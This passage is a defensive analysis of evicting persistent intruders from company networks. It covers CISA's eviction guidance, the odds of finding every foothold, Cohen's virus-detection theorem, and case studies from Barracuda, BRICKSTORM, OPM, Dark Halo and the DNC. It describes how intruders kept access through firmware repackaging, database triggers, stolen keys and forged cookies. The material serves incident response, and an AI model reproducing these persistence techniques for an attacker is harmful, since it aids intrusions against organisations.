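CISA's event is longer mainly because it covers more. Agencies have to separate their own networks from Microsoft's cloud and clean both, check the software on network equipment against the vendor's known-good copies, and reboot every server and workstation. Every computer due for an update has to be switched on, which is difficult when staff work from home. CISA suggests confining computers that connect late to a small isolated segment until they have received the changes. At the valve maker, this would apply to the laptop a salesperson opens at an airport on Monday.

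CISA is also less concerned with secrecy than Aldridge. Its first phase includes closing risky network ports and reducing firewall exceptions, which an attentive intruder would notice. By then the compromise had been public for five months, so the SVR already knew agencies were looking for it.

An agency may keep the rest of its network online if it can identify every compromised internet-connected machine and account and take them offline. Few agencies could be sure of finding them all. CISA notes that an intruder who has stolen many credentials often looks like an ordinary user, because they rely on the network's own services and identities.

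CISA states that every step is necessary for full eviction but doesn't promise that the steps are sufficient. In its announcement of the guidance, CISA (2021) described the aim as reducing the likelihood that the intruder keeps a foothold. CISA tells staff to give senior leaders an assessment of the remaining risk before anyone reconnects the network, and the leaders decide whether to reconnect based on their confidence in the work.

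### The 2025 Eviction Strategies Tool

Most organisations that need such a plan are not SolarWinds victims and have to write their own. Jermaine Roebuck, who led CISA's threat hunting, said in a CISA press release that organisations had struggled for years to identify the right steps and the right order for them. CISA responded with a free planning tool, which MITRE built under contract. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) describes the tool as supporting the containment and eviction phases.

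The tool combines a database of countermeasures called COUN7ER with a web application called Playbook-NG, which selects from it. A responder enters the techniques the intruder used, either from MITRE's public catalogue or in free text, and the application proposes countermeasures for each. The responder then adds any others that seem useful and reviews the finished plan. CISA's list of countermeasures to add has 152 entries, including resetting krbtgt twice, replacing the certificates that sign logins, and rebuilding a compromised host.

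Under the 2021 guidance, an agency first works out how far the intruder has spread. The tool can be used only after that work is done, because *Rapid Remediation Playbooks at Your Fingertips* says it turns "observed behaviors into remediation plans". If a valve maker has found the intruder only on the laptop, it will get a sensible plan for the laptop, but the plan won't include checking the test bench. Some steps also work against compromises the team hasn't found. For example, resetting every password locks the intruder out of accounts that nobody suspected. CISA says the tool can shorten planning to minutes, but the investigation still takes weeks.

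### The arithmetic of completeness

A team that is very good at finding footholds may still miss one. Suppose the intruders have ten footholds and the team has a 95% chance of finding each, independently of the others. It finds 9.5 on average, but the chance that it finds all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

| Chance of finding each foothold | All of 3 | All of 10 | All of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 86% | 60% | 8% |
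| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.9975 (two independent sweeps at 0.95) | 99% | 97.5% | 88% |

In the last row, a second team searches the whole network again, so a foothold survives only if both teams miss it, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The earlier example of when to act assumed that a prepared eviction succeeds 80% of the time. With ten footholds, the team must have about a 0.978 probability of finding each one to reach that rate.

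Real sweeps are not independent, because two teams tend to have the same blind spots. They read the same logs, starting from the same date, and use the same monitoring software on the same machines. If the test-bench computer is too old to run that software, neither team can see it. Malicious code in a router is also hidden from both, because most such software can't inspect routers.

Suppose each foothold has a 4% chance of being somewhere neither team can see, and a single sweep still finds 95% of footholds. A second sweep then raises the chance of finding all ten from 60% to only about 66%. A hundred more sweeps of the same kind would add almost nothing, because the chance that none of the ten is hidden from both teams is 0.96^10, or about 66%. The team would do better to use a different method, such as recording traffic at the edge of the network, where even a machine without monitoring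 software is visible when it contacts the outside.

Footholds can also depend on each other, which helps the defender. If all ten ran the same malware and contacted the same server, finding one would expose the rest, and the chance of finding all ten would be close to 95%. The attackers Aldridge describes give each piece of malware its own addresses, which keeps the defender's chance at the lower figure.

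The defender's best option is to remove some footholds without having to find them. Suppose six of the ten are stolen passwords and forged tickets. A complete credential reset removes all six, whether or not anyone knew about them, so the team has to find only the other four. With a 95% chance of finding each one, its chance of removing every foothold rises from 60% to 81%. Rebuilding every workstation also removes footholds nobody has found, but it takes much more work.

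### What Cohen's theorem rules out

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no software can examine every program on every machine and perfectly identify the malicious ones. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a version of itself, and asked whether a detector could always tell a virus from any other program.

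Suppose a detector could correctly tell whether any program is a virus. Cohen describes a program that contains a copy of this detector and runs it on itself. The program infects other files if the detector reports no virus, and does nothing harmful if the detector reports one. The detector is wrong in both cases, so no detector can be right about every program.

Evans reaches the same conclusion with a different argument in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. He takes an arbitrary program, prevents it from changing real files, and adds an instruction at the end to infect something. The result acts as a virus only if the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore tell whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can do that. Similar arguments apply to almost any behaviour a defender might care about, including that of a backdoor.

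The theorem shows that every detector fails on some program, but a detector could still be right nearly all the time. It could also catch every virus if its users accepted false alarms, in the extreme case by flagging every program. Evans adds that the proof assumes unlimited memory. On a real computer, whether a program is a virus can be determined in principle, though doing so by brute force would take an absurd amount of time. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) replaces the question with an assessment of security risk, which a program can decide for a large class of behaviours.

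Cohen pointed out that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus. His example virus starts with the line 1234567, so a scanner need only look for that line. An attacker who knows about the scanner can change the line to 123456 to evade it. Such evasion is a more realistic problem for the valve maker than the paradox, because intruders can buy the same antivirus product and adjust a backdoor until the product no longer detects it.

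Defenders can also check whether a program is identical to the copy the vendor published. A computer can do this almost at once, whereas judging whether a program is malicious is hard. CISA recommends this comparison for network equipment. It works only if the vendor's copy is clean, which was not the case for Orion.

Cohen's theorem concerns a detector that is given a program to examine, so it isn't the main reason a search can't prove an intruder has gone. The valve maker's team may never examine the test bench, and the VPN login isn't a program. In their 2024 Active Directory guidance, quoted by The Stack, the agencies explain that many compromises are hard to detect, even for mature security teams, because they exploit legitimate functions.

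Cohen warned in his paper that if a system keeps running while defenders clean it, a program they have just disinfected can catch the virus again, and they may chase it forever. He thought removal would probably require some interruption of service unless the cure spread faster than the virus. This is the argument for disconnecting the network over a weekend. He also noted that defenders who know when a virus arrived can delete every file written since, without working out which are infected. The valve maker could do the same if it knew the date of the first intrusion and could trust the dates on its files. However, an intruder with administrator's rights can alter those dates.

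### The morning after

Aldridge writes that the day after the remediation event is a "clean slate" if the investigation has effectively determined the scope and the company has carried out the right measures. With those conditions the claim is nearly true by definition, but nobody at the valve maker can observe whether they hold. Later in the same paper, he drops the conditions and describes a company that starts with "zero compromised systems", which is more than his method can establish.

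His own advice is more cautious than the phrase. He recommends changing all passwords, partly in case the investigation missed a backdoor, and he has the company set up alerts before the event so that it notices a new compromise promptly. Aldridge tells his audience that winning means making the attackers' job harder when they return and finding them sooner. The evidence better supports CISA's position that some risk remains and that leaders should hear how much.

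A quiet period after the event adds some evidence that the intruder is gone, but how much depends on the intruder. Suppose the team had a 60% chance of finding every foothold, which leaves a 40% chance that one survived. If a surviving intruder would have a 90% chance of setting off an alert within a month, a month without alerts lowers that 40% to about 6%. If the intruder is patient and would have only a 10% chance of setting one off, the same quiet month lowers it only to 37.5%. CISA asks agencies for extended vigilance because the SolarWinds intruder had shown "extreme patience with follow-on activity".

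The clean slate is more useful as a rule for action than as a description of the network. Aldridge's switch from watching intruders to containing them immediately makes sense even if a foothold survived, because the intruders have lost their passwords and already know the company is after them.

After containing the machine, the company should base its next step on what caused the alert. If an engineer has just opened another malicious price list, the team is probably dealing with a new attack that it caught early. If a backdoor was there before the weekend, the scoping was wrong and the team has to redo it. An attempt to log in with a password that the company has since changed is harder to interpret. It may come from a forgotten script, or from an intruder who has found another way in and is trying the passwords stolen last time.

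## Footholds that survive patching, resets and restored backups

Suppose the valve maker's team searches again after the eviction and finds the intruders in the VPN appliance that staff use to connect from home. The obvious remedies (installing the vendor's update, resetting the device and restoring its settings from a backup) each replace only part of what is on the device. Intruders who know which part can put a foothold in the rest.

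| Remedy | What it changes | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | The vendor's own programs | Files and accounts the intruder added |
| Reinstallation | The operating system | Code that runs before or beneath it |
| Restored backup | Settings and data | Anything malicious in the backup |
| Password reset | The password | Open sessions, certificates and the secrets behind one-time codes |
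| New hardware | The device | Imported settings and stolen credentials |

### Appliances that security software cannot inspect

An appliance is a computer sold with its own software for a single job, such as filtering email. Monitoring software rarely runs on one, and vendors usually give owners no direct access to its operating system or files, according to Mandiant's *Chinese Espionage Operations Targeting The Visibility Gap* (2024). The valve maker can open the VPN appliance's settings page but can't see which programs the appliance is running. Intruders can also switch off the little logging an appliance does. One version of the BOLDMOVE backdoor disabled two logging programs on devices made by Fortinet, a security vendor.

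Updating such devices often fails to shut intruders out because a patch only fixes the flaw that let them in, which they no longer need. Fortinet disclosed a simple example in April 2025. Intruders had used known flaws to break into its FortiGate firewalls and had left a shortcut from a folder used by the VPN's web pages to the device's main file system. They could still read files there, including the configuration, after the owner had patched the flaws. Later updates removed the shortcut, but owners also had to assume that the intruders had copied any passwords in the configuration.

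Restricting who can connect to an appliance may not work either. In one of Mandiant's cases, administrators stopped an espionage group from connecting directly to a device that managed the victim's Fortinet firewalls. The group then reached the device through a firewall it had also compromised, installed a tool for redirecting traffic and regained its access.

Espionage groups exploit the same lack of visibility when they install the BRICKSTORM backdoor on routers and VPN equipment. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) report in *Another BRICKSTORM* that intruders using it went undetected for 393 days on average. The intruders typically worked through the backdoor on one appliance and kept two or more other compromised appliances in reserve, so removing the active copy only forced them to switch to another.

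In one case, the intruders installed a new copy of their backdoor after the victim had begun its incident response. They put it on an internal server that managed the victim's virtual machines and set it not to contact its command-and-control server until a date months later. If defenders can detect the backdoor only by its network traffic, a month without alerts before that date is no evidence that the intruder has gone.

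Yoder and colleagues advise defenders to first list every appliance, including any that should have been decommissioned. Defenders can then look for appliances that contact internet addresses other than the manufacturer's, or that log in to Windows computers, which they rarely need to do. Searching for known command-and-control domains is much less useful, because Mandiant never saw the intruders reuse one for a second victim.

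Rules that match features of the malware's code have worked best for detecting it. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with the NSA and Canada's Cyber Centre, provides such rules, based on 11 samples. In several cases the intruders had deleted BRICKSTORM from the live system and investigators found it only in backup images, so a company should keep old backups as evidence even if it would never restore from them.

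### The Barracuda email gateways

The best-documented failure of patching involves Barracuda Networks' Email Security Gateway, an appliance that checks incoming mail for spam and malware. Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues trace the attacks to at least 10 October 2022 in *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (2023). A group Mandiant calls UNC4841 and links with high confidence to Chinese espionage emailed victims archive files with commands hidden in a file name. The gateway ran the commands when it scanned the attachment, so no employee had to open the message. The emails looked like clumsy spam, probably so that analysts would not examine them.

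Barracuda hired Mandiant on 18 May 2023 after receiving reports of unusual traffic from its gateways, according to Krebs on Security (2023). It patched the flaw on 20 May and issued a script on 21 May to help remove the intruders, who began changing their malware the same day. Between 22 and 24 May, the intruders targeted victims in at least 16 countries, altering seven components of one backdoor and at least two of another to keep the fixes from working.

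Barracuda announced the attacks publicly on 23 May. A week later, the intruders began installing a new backdoor, which Mandiant calls DEPTHCHARGE. A second wave of activity, the most intense of the campaign, came in early June, according to Mandiant's researchers in Duo's *Researchers Detail New Backdoors Used in Barracuda ESG Attacks*. For another backdoor, SKIPJACK, the intruders used a script that checked whether their code was still inside one of Barracuda's modules and put it back if it was missing.

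The attackers reserved the new tools for high-priority victims. Mandiant found SKIPJACK on about 5.8% of the compromised Barracuda gateways and DEPTHCHARGE on about 2.64%, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant reveals new backdoors used in Barracuda ESG attacks*. Governments and technology companies were prominent among the targets.

On 31 May, and again on 6 June, Barracuda advised customers to replace compromised gateways. Mandiant gave the same advice regardless of which patches customers had installed, and CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) repeated it. In August, the FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023) called the patches ineffective and told customers to remove every gateway of this type. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Barracuda maintained that its patch had fully fixed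 the flaw and that replacement was a precaution.

The disagreement arises partly because a patch can block new intrusions without removing intruders who are already inside. Mandiant found no newly compromised gateways after the patch, which suggests that Barracuda had closed the way in. But the intruders remained active on gateways they already controlled, and the FBI was still seeing active intrusions three months later. The word "precaution" therefore understated the risk to the owners of those gateways.

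Barracuda's first fixes alerted the intruders before anyone could remove them everywhere, which was the drawback Aldridge had warned about. But Barracuda could hardly have waited, because only about 5% of active gateways showed signs of compromise, and the other 95% would have remained open to attack without a patch.

The hardware itself may not have been beyond saving. Rapid7's *Total Compromise of Physical Barracuda ESG Appliances* (2023) took Barracuda's switch from patching to replacement as a sign that even wiping a gateway might not remove the malware. The backdoors that Mandiant and CISA later described were in the gateway's files and database, so a complete wipe from a trusted source might have removed them. But a customer with no access to the operating system could not do that reliably or check the result. Replacing the device meant the customer did not have to find every place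 the malware was hidden.

### Firmware, boot code and the layers underneath

Firmware is the software built into a device, including the code that starts it. An update that replaces the firmware should remove malware stored there. *Another Malware with Persistence* (Schneier on Security, 2023), citing Mandiant's research, describes malware that survived such updates on SonicWall remote-access appliances. The malware checked every ten seconds for a new firmware update. When one arrived, the malware unpacked it, added itself and an extra account with full privileges, and repackaged the update for the owner to install.

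The update failed because the compromised device installed it. It is safer to install a fresh copy of the firmware from a clean computer, without relying on any program already on the device. If the vendor offers no way to do that, the owner has to send the device back or replace it.

Boot code is harder to clean because it runs before the operating system and can reload the malware at every start. Reinstalling the operating system leaves it in place. In September 2025, Cisco disclosed that intruders had altered the boot code of some of its ASA 5500-X firewalls so their access survived restarts and software upgrades. Cisco had seen this only on models without Secure Boot, a feature that checks the digital signature of start-up code before running it. Some of these models were at or near the end of Cisco's support, and CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect firewalls whose support had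 ended. Replacing an affected firewall with a newer one that has Secure Boot removes the altered code and makes the attack harder to repeat.

Virtual machines have a similar weakness. Many companies run several of them on one physical server, called the host, using a program called a hypervisor. Mandiant found that one espionage group had installed backdoors on hypervisors and used them to run commands inside the virtual machines. The commands travelled over an internal channel that network firewalls and most monitoring tools can't detect. If the valve maker's file server were a virtual machine on such a host, rebuilding it every weekend would leave the backdoor in place, so the team would have to rebuild the physical host first.

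### Configuration files and backups

DEPTHCHARGE was designed to survive replacement of the gateway. The intruders hid part of it as a trigger in the gateway's settings database. A trigger is an instruction that a database carries out automatically when a certain event occurs. CISA, which calls the same backdoor SUBMARINE, found that this trigger ran with full privileges just before the database deleted a row.

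A customer replacing a gateway would normally export the old device's settings and import them into the new one. The exported settings included the trigger, so importing them installed the backdoor on a clean machine. Mandiant reports that the intruders survived a complete device replacement this way in a small number of cases. They used DEPTHCHARGE more after Barracuda announced the replacements, so they had probably expected that advice.

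A settings file can contain instructions that the device will carry out. A customer who replaced the gateway promptly might have checked the exported settings for signs of compromise, as Nelson and colleagues advise, and found nothing, because CISA didn't publish its analysis of this backdoor until late July, about seven weeks after Barracuda repeated its advice to replace the gateways. Typing the settings into the new device by hand is tedious, but it doesn't require anyone to know what the malware looks like.

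Another option is to restore a backup from before the intrusion. Since DEPTHCHARGE first appeared on 30 May, settings exported earlier that month would probably not have contained it, though they might have contained other changes the intruders had made since October. Restoring a backup is much less effective against an intruder like the one behind BRICKSTORM, because a victim would need a backup more than a year old and often couldn't tell how old it had to be, as its logs no longer covered the first break-in. Backups of ordinary servers can also contain an intruder's changes, and intruders have come back through them.

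### Credentials and tokens

Replacing the gateway also doesn't change the passwords that passed through the old one. In several cases, Mandiant found that the intruders had read passwords in emails stored on the gateway and used them to log in to webmail on the first attempt. Rapid7 passed on a list of credentials to change for services connected to the gateway, such as Active Directory and file servers. A company that changed only those credentials would have missed a password that one employee had emailed to another.

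The intruders also copied certificates and their private keys, which a server uses to prove its identity. Larsen and colleagues recommend revoking and reissuing every certificate that was on a compromised gateway, changing every credential stored on it, and monitoring the whole network for attempts to use the old certificates or credentials.

Some secrets keep working after a password change. An authenticator app calculates its six-digit codes from a seed, a secret number that it shares with the server. Anyone who copies the seed can calculate the same codes. Google Cloud's account of attacks on SonicWall's SMA 100 appliances describes a known flaw that exposes seeds, account credentials and session tokens. A browser presents a session token as proof of login so that the user doesn't have to enter a password on every page. Intruders with stolen credentials and seeds could get back into appliances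 even after their owners had updated them.

The valve maker therefore has to end every open session and issue new seeds as well as new passwords. Doing this after replacing or cleaning the compromised device is safer, as with the password reset during the eviction. The intruders in the SonicWall case had also installed a rootkit, a program that hides other malware, and it altered how the appliance started.

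An intruder can steal credentials without running a program on the server that holds them. In at least two BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders used the server that managed the virtual machines to copy important ones, including the Active Directory server. They could then extract the password database from the copy without switching it on, so the security software installed on it would not run. The original server would show no sign of the theft. A company that finds BRICKSTORM on its virtual-machine manager should plan to reset every credential, even if its Active Directory server looks untouched.

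### A backdoor that repairs itself

A recent attack on websites built with WordPress, a popular publishing program, is a small-scale example of footholds that can restore each other. The Hacker News' *WordPress Backdoor Rebuilds Itself After Cleanup Using Files, Database, and Shared Memory* (2026) describes research by the security firm Sucuri. The malware, SC, stores its payload in at least eight places across the site's files, its database and the server's working memory, and each can rebuild all the others.

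If the site's owner deletes the malicious plugin, another file recreates it. If the owner deletes every infected file, the next visit to the site restores them from the database or from memory. Scheduled tasks can also reinstall the malware without a visit. The copy in memory remains after the files and database entries are deleted, and on a server shared by several customers, it may belong to another customer's account.

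Missing one foothold therefore does more harm here than in the earlier company network calculation, because an owner who removes seven of the eight copies will soon have all eight again. Deleting the copies one at a time while the site is running will fail even if the owner knows where all eight are.

The owner would do better to take the site offline, stop its scheduled tasks and rebuild it from clean files on another server. On shared hosting, the hosting company may have to clear the memory. The reasoning is the same as for a coordinated eviction, though most company networks are too large to rebuild whole. Sucuri doesn't know how SC gets into sites, so the owner also has to check for outdated plugins and weak passwords to avoid a fresh infection.

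### When to replace the hardware

Revision 3's condition for replacing hardware is that a highly sophisticated intruder has not revealed all its methods. Taken literally, this covers almost every espionage case, because responders rarely know that they have seen everything. For example, Microsoft's September 2026 analysis of NeedyMantis, malware that hackers had used for long-term access to networks, described how an older version survived restarts but not how the newer one did (The Hacker News, *Hackers Use NeedyMantis to Maintain Long-Term Access in Breached Networks*, 2026).

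A company can weigh the cost of new hardware against the risk that it removes. Let p be the chance that the intruder keeps access if the company only reinstalls the software, and r the chance that it keeps access despite new hardware. If continued access would cost the company L, replacement is worth its extra cost C when:

(p − r)L > C

Suppose continued access would cost the valve maker $2 million. The figures below are invented.

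| | VPN appliance | 300 laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of continued access after reinstalling (p) | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of continued access after replacing (r) | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss avoided | $160,000 | $16,000 |
| Extra cost of replacing (C) | $20,000 | $450,000 |

On these figures, the company should replace the appliance and reinstall the laptops. The recommendations differ mostly because replacing 300 laptops is expensive, but also because p is lower for the laptops. The team can reinstall a laptop from a clean source and run monitoring software on it afterwards, whereas it can do little to inspect the appliance. If an investigator found altered boot code on one laptop, p would rise for the rest, and the company would have to redo the calculation.

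The result also depends on how the company sets up the new device. If it imports the old settings unchecked and keeps the old passwords, r might rise from 2% to 9%. Replacement would then avoid an expected loss of $20,000, which is no more than it costs.

Barracuda supplied its replacements free, according to TechTarget, so its customers had to pay only for the labour and put up with an interruption to their email. The owner of an unsupported firewall has to buy a new one, and a small organisation may be tempted to leave the old one running. If it can't afford a replacement at once, it would be safer to disconnect the firewall and do without remote access for a while.

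Replacement still requires the company to trust the manufacturer, including the compilers and other tools used to build the new device's software. But unlike reinstallation, it leaves the old device intact as evidence. The valve maker should disconnect the old device, copy its drives and keep it, because a later advisory may describe a backdoor that nobody knew to look for at the time.

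## How intruders came back after a cleanup

Three months after the eviction, an alert shows someone copying drawings from the valve maker's rebuilt file server. The choice of files suggests the same intruders are back. How they got in determines what the company should do now and whether the cleanup team made a mistake.

The team may have missed a foothold, such as the test-bench computer. It may have left a way in, such as an unpatched flaw in the VPN appliance or a stolen password or key that still worked. Or the cleanup may have removed everything, and the intruders may have attacked again by sending another engineer another price list.

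| Cause of return | What would have prevented it | What to do now |
|---|---|---|
| Missed foothold | A wider search, using methods that cover machines the first one couldn't see | Scope the whole intrusion again before the next eviction |
| Open way in | Learning how the intruders entered and fixing the flaw | Close it, then check every machine they could reach through it |
| Working credential | Replacing every password, key and session, not only those known to be stolen | Finish the reset and trace where the intruders used the credential |
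| New attack | Nothing in the cleanup itself, only better defences afterwards | Contain it at once, before the intruders spread |

Misdiagnosing how intruders got back in can give them more time in the network. If the team assumes a new attack when they came through the test bench, it will isolate one machine and leave their foothold in place. The team may also spend six weeks watching intruders it could have stopped that afternoon if it assumes it missed a foothold when an engineer has just opened a malicious file.

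The causes can overlap, because a forgotten backdoor is more useful to an intruder who also has a working password. The line between a way in that was left open and a new attack is also unclear. It seems fair to blame the cleanup if the intruders reuse their old route or a flaw the defenders could have known about and fixed, but not if they use a flaw that nobody had yet discovered.

### The second intruder at the Office of Personnel Management

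In 2014 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency, held the files from background investigations of people who needed security clearances. Staff of the House Oversight Committee spent a year investigating how intruders stole those files. Much of what follows comes from the committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) and from press accounts of the full report.

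On 20 March 2014, US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told OPM that data was leaving its network. Tucker (2016) reports in *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack* that the suspicious traffic ran between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m. With help from the FBI, the NSA and others, OPM chose to watch the intruder, whom the committee calls Hacker X1.

While OPM watched, the intruder X1 copied documents about the systems that held the background investigations. A witness told the committee that these documents would help anyone who wanted the investigation files, because they showed how the systems fitted together and might name accounts and machines.

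On 7 May, another intruder, Hacker X2, logged in with credentials that OPM had issued for a contractor at KeyPoint, which carried out background investigations. X2 installed malware and created a backdoor, and OPM didn't notice. Krebs on Security (2016) quotes the committee's finding that gaps in OPM's security had kept the agency from seeing X2.

OPM decided to evict X1 after seeing it load keyloggers onto the workstations of several database administrators. On 27 May, under a plan it called the "Big Bang", the agency reset administrative accounts, replaced user accounts that X1 had compromised, and took compromised systems offline. Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of information security operations, told investigators that the agency no longer risked acting too early but now risked leaving the intruder in too long. The committee agrees that the plan expelled X1.

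X2 was still inside OPM's network, and in June it opened a remote-desktop session that reached sensitive servers used for background investigations. It probably got into OPM's mainframe too. During July and August it copied the background files. In July, OPM responded to press reports by acknowledging the earlier theft and saying the thieves had taken no personally identifiable information. In December X2 took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees from a data centre at the Department of the Interior, and around 26 March 2015 it took fingerprints. According to Krebs on Security, the thefts exposed background files on more than 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them.

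On 15 April 2015, OPM told US-CERT about suspicious traffic to a website called opmsecurity.org, which a contractor in OPM's security operations group had noticed. Someone had registered the address under the name Steve Rogers, the comic-book hero Captain America. According to FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015), US-CERT loaded the details into the government's intrusion-detection system and found that the personnel records were at risk two days later. On 23 April, nearly eleven months after the Big Bang cleanup, it found signs of the December theft in old network traffic records.

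Strictly speaking, X2 had never left, because the cleanup missed its foothold. X1 and X2 may not have worked for the same organisation. In its summary of *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), the committee calls the breaches "likely connected and possibly coordinated", and Tucker quotes its reasons: the two shared a target, were similarly sophisticated and struck at similar times. This suggests a link but doesn't prove one, since two rival teams could easily want the same files. Whether they were connected made little practical difference to OPM. Investigators who start from a known intruder and follow each link to the next machine will find another intruder only if the two share a machine, an account or a server, so OPM also needed to search for intruders with no visible connection to X1.

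The reset that Tucker describes covered only administrators and users known to be compromised. Resetting every password would have cancelled the contractor's credentials, but X2 already had a backdoor by 27 May and might have kept its access anyway. The backdoor also weakens the committee's claim that two-factor login for remote users would have ended X2's access. Two-factor login could well have stopped the login on 7 May. But OPM adopted it only in early 2015, and X2 still took the fingerprints in late March 2015, so the change either came too late or did not close the backdoor.

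Evicting X1 earlier might still have failed, although the OPM case is often told as a warning against watching intruders. OPM watched X1 for 68 days, longer than Aldridge's four to eight weeks, and X2's foothold dates from day 48. An eviction at six weeks would have come before X2's login, but the contractor's password would still have worked. The committee also dates the first activity linked to the later thefts to December 2013, and the first known access to OPM's network to July 2012.

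A better criticism is that OPM spent those 68 days looking mainly at one intruder. Tucker reports that the committee faulted the agency for being slow to deploy a detection tool from the security firm Cylance. When OPM used it, a Cylance official said, it "lit up like a Christmas tree". The observation could have justified losing the documents if OPM had used the time to search the rest of its network with a similar tool.

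OPM's acting director disagreed with much of the report. The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, declined to support it, partly because he thought it neglected the role of contractors in security. His objection has some merit, since X2 got in with a contractor's login and nobody has established how X2 obtained the credentials.

### One think tank and several ways back

Volexity, a security firm, removed a group it calls Dark Halo from a US think tank's network more than once in 2019 and 2020, but the group found different ways back in. *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (Volexity, 2020) links the group to the attack on SolarWinds customers.

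Dark Halo wanted the email of certain executives, policy experts and IT staff, and it collected it mostly in weekly operations. This helps explain why the group kept coming back. A thief could copy OPM's background files once and leave, but the think tank's staff wrote new email every day, which the group could not collect while it was locked out.

In the first incident, Volexity found several tools and backdoors that had kept Dark Halo hidden for years, and removed the group. Zetter (2023), in *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply Chain Hack Ever*, reports that the group soon returned through a backdoor it had planted three years earlier and had never used. "We shut down one door, and they quickly went to the other," Volexity's Steven Adair told her. Volexity's account doesn't list this return as a separate incident, so it may have happened during the first one. An unused backdoor leaves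 little for investigators to find in network records, like the BRICKSTORM copy that its operators had set to stay silent for months.

The second incident Volexity describes began when Dark Halo exploited a flaw in the Exchange Control Panel, the web page for managing the think tank's mail server. Volexity doesn't say whether a fix was available during the earlier cleanup, so this could have been a way in that the cleanup left open or a new attack.

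Near the end of that incident, investigators saw Dark Halo reading a mailbox that should have required a second proof of identity through Duo. The mail server's logs recorded the correct username and password but no request for the second proof, and Duo's logs recorded no login attempt at all. The group had stolen a secret key that the mail server used for its connection to Duo, and used it to calculate a valid value for a cookie, a small piece of data that a browser presents to a website. The server treated that cookie as evidence that the user had already passed Duo's check, so it required only the username and password.

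Volexity doesn't say when the group stole the key, though CISA wrote in a US government alert that the group had stolen it "previously". If the theft happened before the first cleanup, changing every password would not have helped, because nobody had changed the key. Volexity recommends replacing all such keys after a breach. It also warns against new passwords that resemble the old ones, since an intruder who knows someone used "Spring2020!" can guess "Summer2020!". The valve maker's mass reset would probably produce hundreds of passwords like that unless the team blocked them.

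In June and July 2020, Dark Halo came back through the think tank's copy of Orion, the SolarWinds product that the group had tampered with before it reached customers. No cleanup of the think tank's own network could have prevented this. Volexity suspected the Orion server but couldn't work out how the intruders had used it, partly because several restarts had wiped the evidence in the machines' memory. It therefore didn't report the breach to SolarWinds. The security firm FireEye published the explanation on 13 December.

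During this last incident, the group also added its own devices to the list of those allowed to synchronise with several mailboxes. Such an entry is a setting on the mail server, so antivirus software has no malicious file to detect, and the entry would remain even if the think tank rebuilt all its laptops.

The think tank needed a different response to each return. A more thorough search might have found the old backdoor, and replacing the Duo key would have cut off the intruders' access to the mailbox. The think tank could only hope to notice the Orion attack quickly. The repeated returns are therefore weaker evidence than they seem about the quality of any single cleanup.

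### The Democratic National Committee

The responders and the prosecutors have both published dates for the 2016 intrusion into the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party. CrowdStrike (2020), the security firm the DNC hired, says it began work on 1 May, started a coordinated eviction on 10 June and finished on 13 June. The prosecutors' dates are in *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (Grand Jury for the District of Columbia, 2018), an indictment of twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Although an indictment is only an accusation, this one is unusually specific.

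According to the indictment, a Linux version of the GRU's X-Agent malware stayed on the DNC's network until about October 2016, four months after the eviction. CrowdStrike says there is no indication of later breaches on any DNC machine that its product protected. Both statements could be true, because the Linux machine may not have been running the product, and malware left over from April would not count as a later breach. The indictment doesn't allege that anyone used the implant after June, so the officers may have kept it in reserve or lost interest.

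The officers knew that someone was investigating them. On 31 May, ten days before the eviction began, one of them looked up what CrowdStrike had published about X-Agent. The next day the group used a widely available cleaning program to try to erase its traces from the network of a sister organisation, the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC). The eviction still largely worked there. On 20 June, after CrowdStrike had disabled X-Agent on the DCCC network, the officers spent more than seven hours trying unsuccessfully to reconnect to it.

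They also tried passwords they had stolen earlier. The indictment doesn't say whether any of these gave them access to the network. Shortly after 14 June, however, the officers used a stolen DCCC login to alter the committee's website so that it sent visitors to an imitation of a fundraising site. At least one stolen credential therefore still worked after the intrusion was discovered, although the dates don't show whether it still worked after the cleanup.

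In September, the officers got into DNC computers at a cloud provider, which held test versions of the party's analytics software. They used the provider's backup function to copy the systems and moved the copies to accounts they had opened with the same company. CrowdStrike's timeline, which draws on the special counsel's report, puts the theft at about 300 gigabytes. Neither document explains how the officers got in, so they may have used a login that nobody changed in June or carried out a new attack. The valve maker would be wise to include any computers it rents in its list of systems to search.

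The case also shows that intruders can keep stealing data while defenders prepare to evict them. The GRU stole thousands of emails from the DNC's mail server between about 25 May and 1 June, more than three weeks after CrowdStrike had started work. CrowdStrike defends its schedule as standard practice, and 40 days of preparation is within Aldridge's range. But a political party's email in an election year seems to qualify for Aldridge's exception for early, limited containment. Restricting the mail server in early May might have alerted the officers, but they were studying CrowdStrike by the end of the month anyway.

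### Returns that are harder to classify

Intruders' return can be a sign that the cleanup worked. SecureWorks' *Tales from the Trenches* describes intruders who had been logging in to an organisation's VPN. Responders closed the intruders' routes in, changed the credentials and evicted them. Two months later, SecureWorks' monitoring software detected the PlugX backdoor, which had probably arrived as a fake résumé emailed to someone in recruitment. SecureWorks thinks the intruders turned to malware because the organisation now required a second proof of identity for all remote access.

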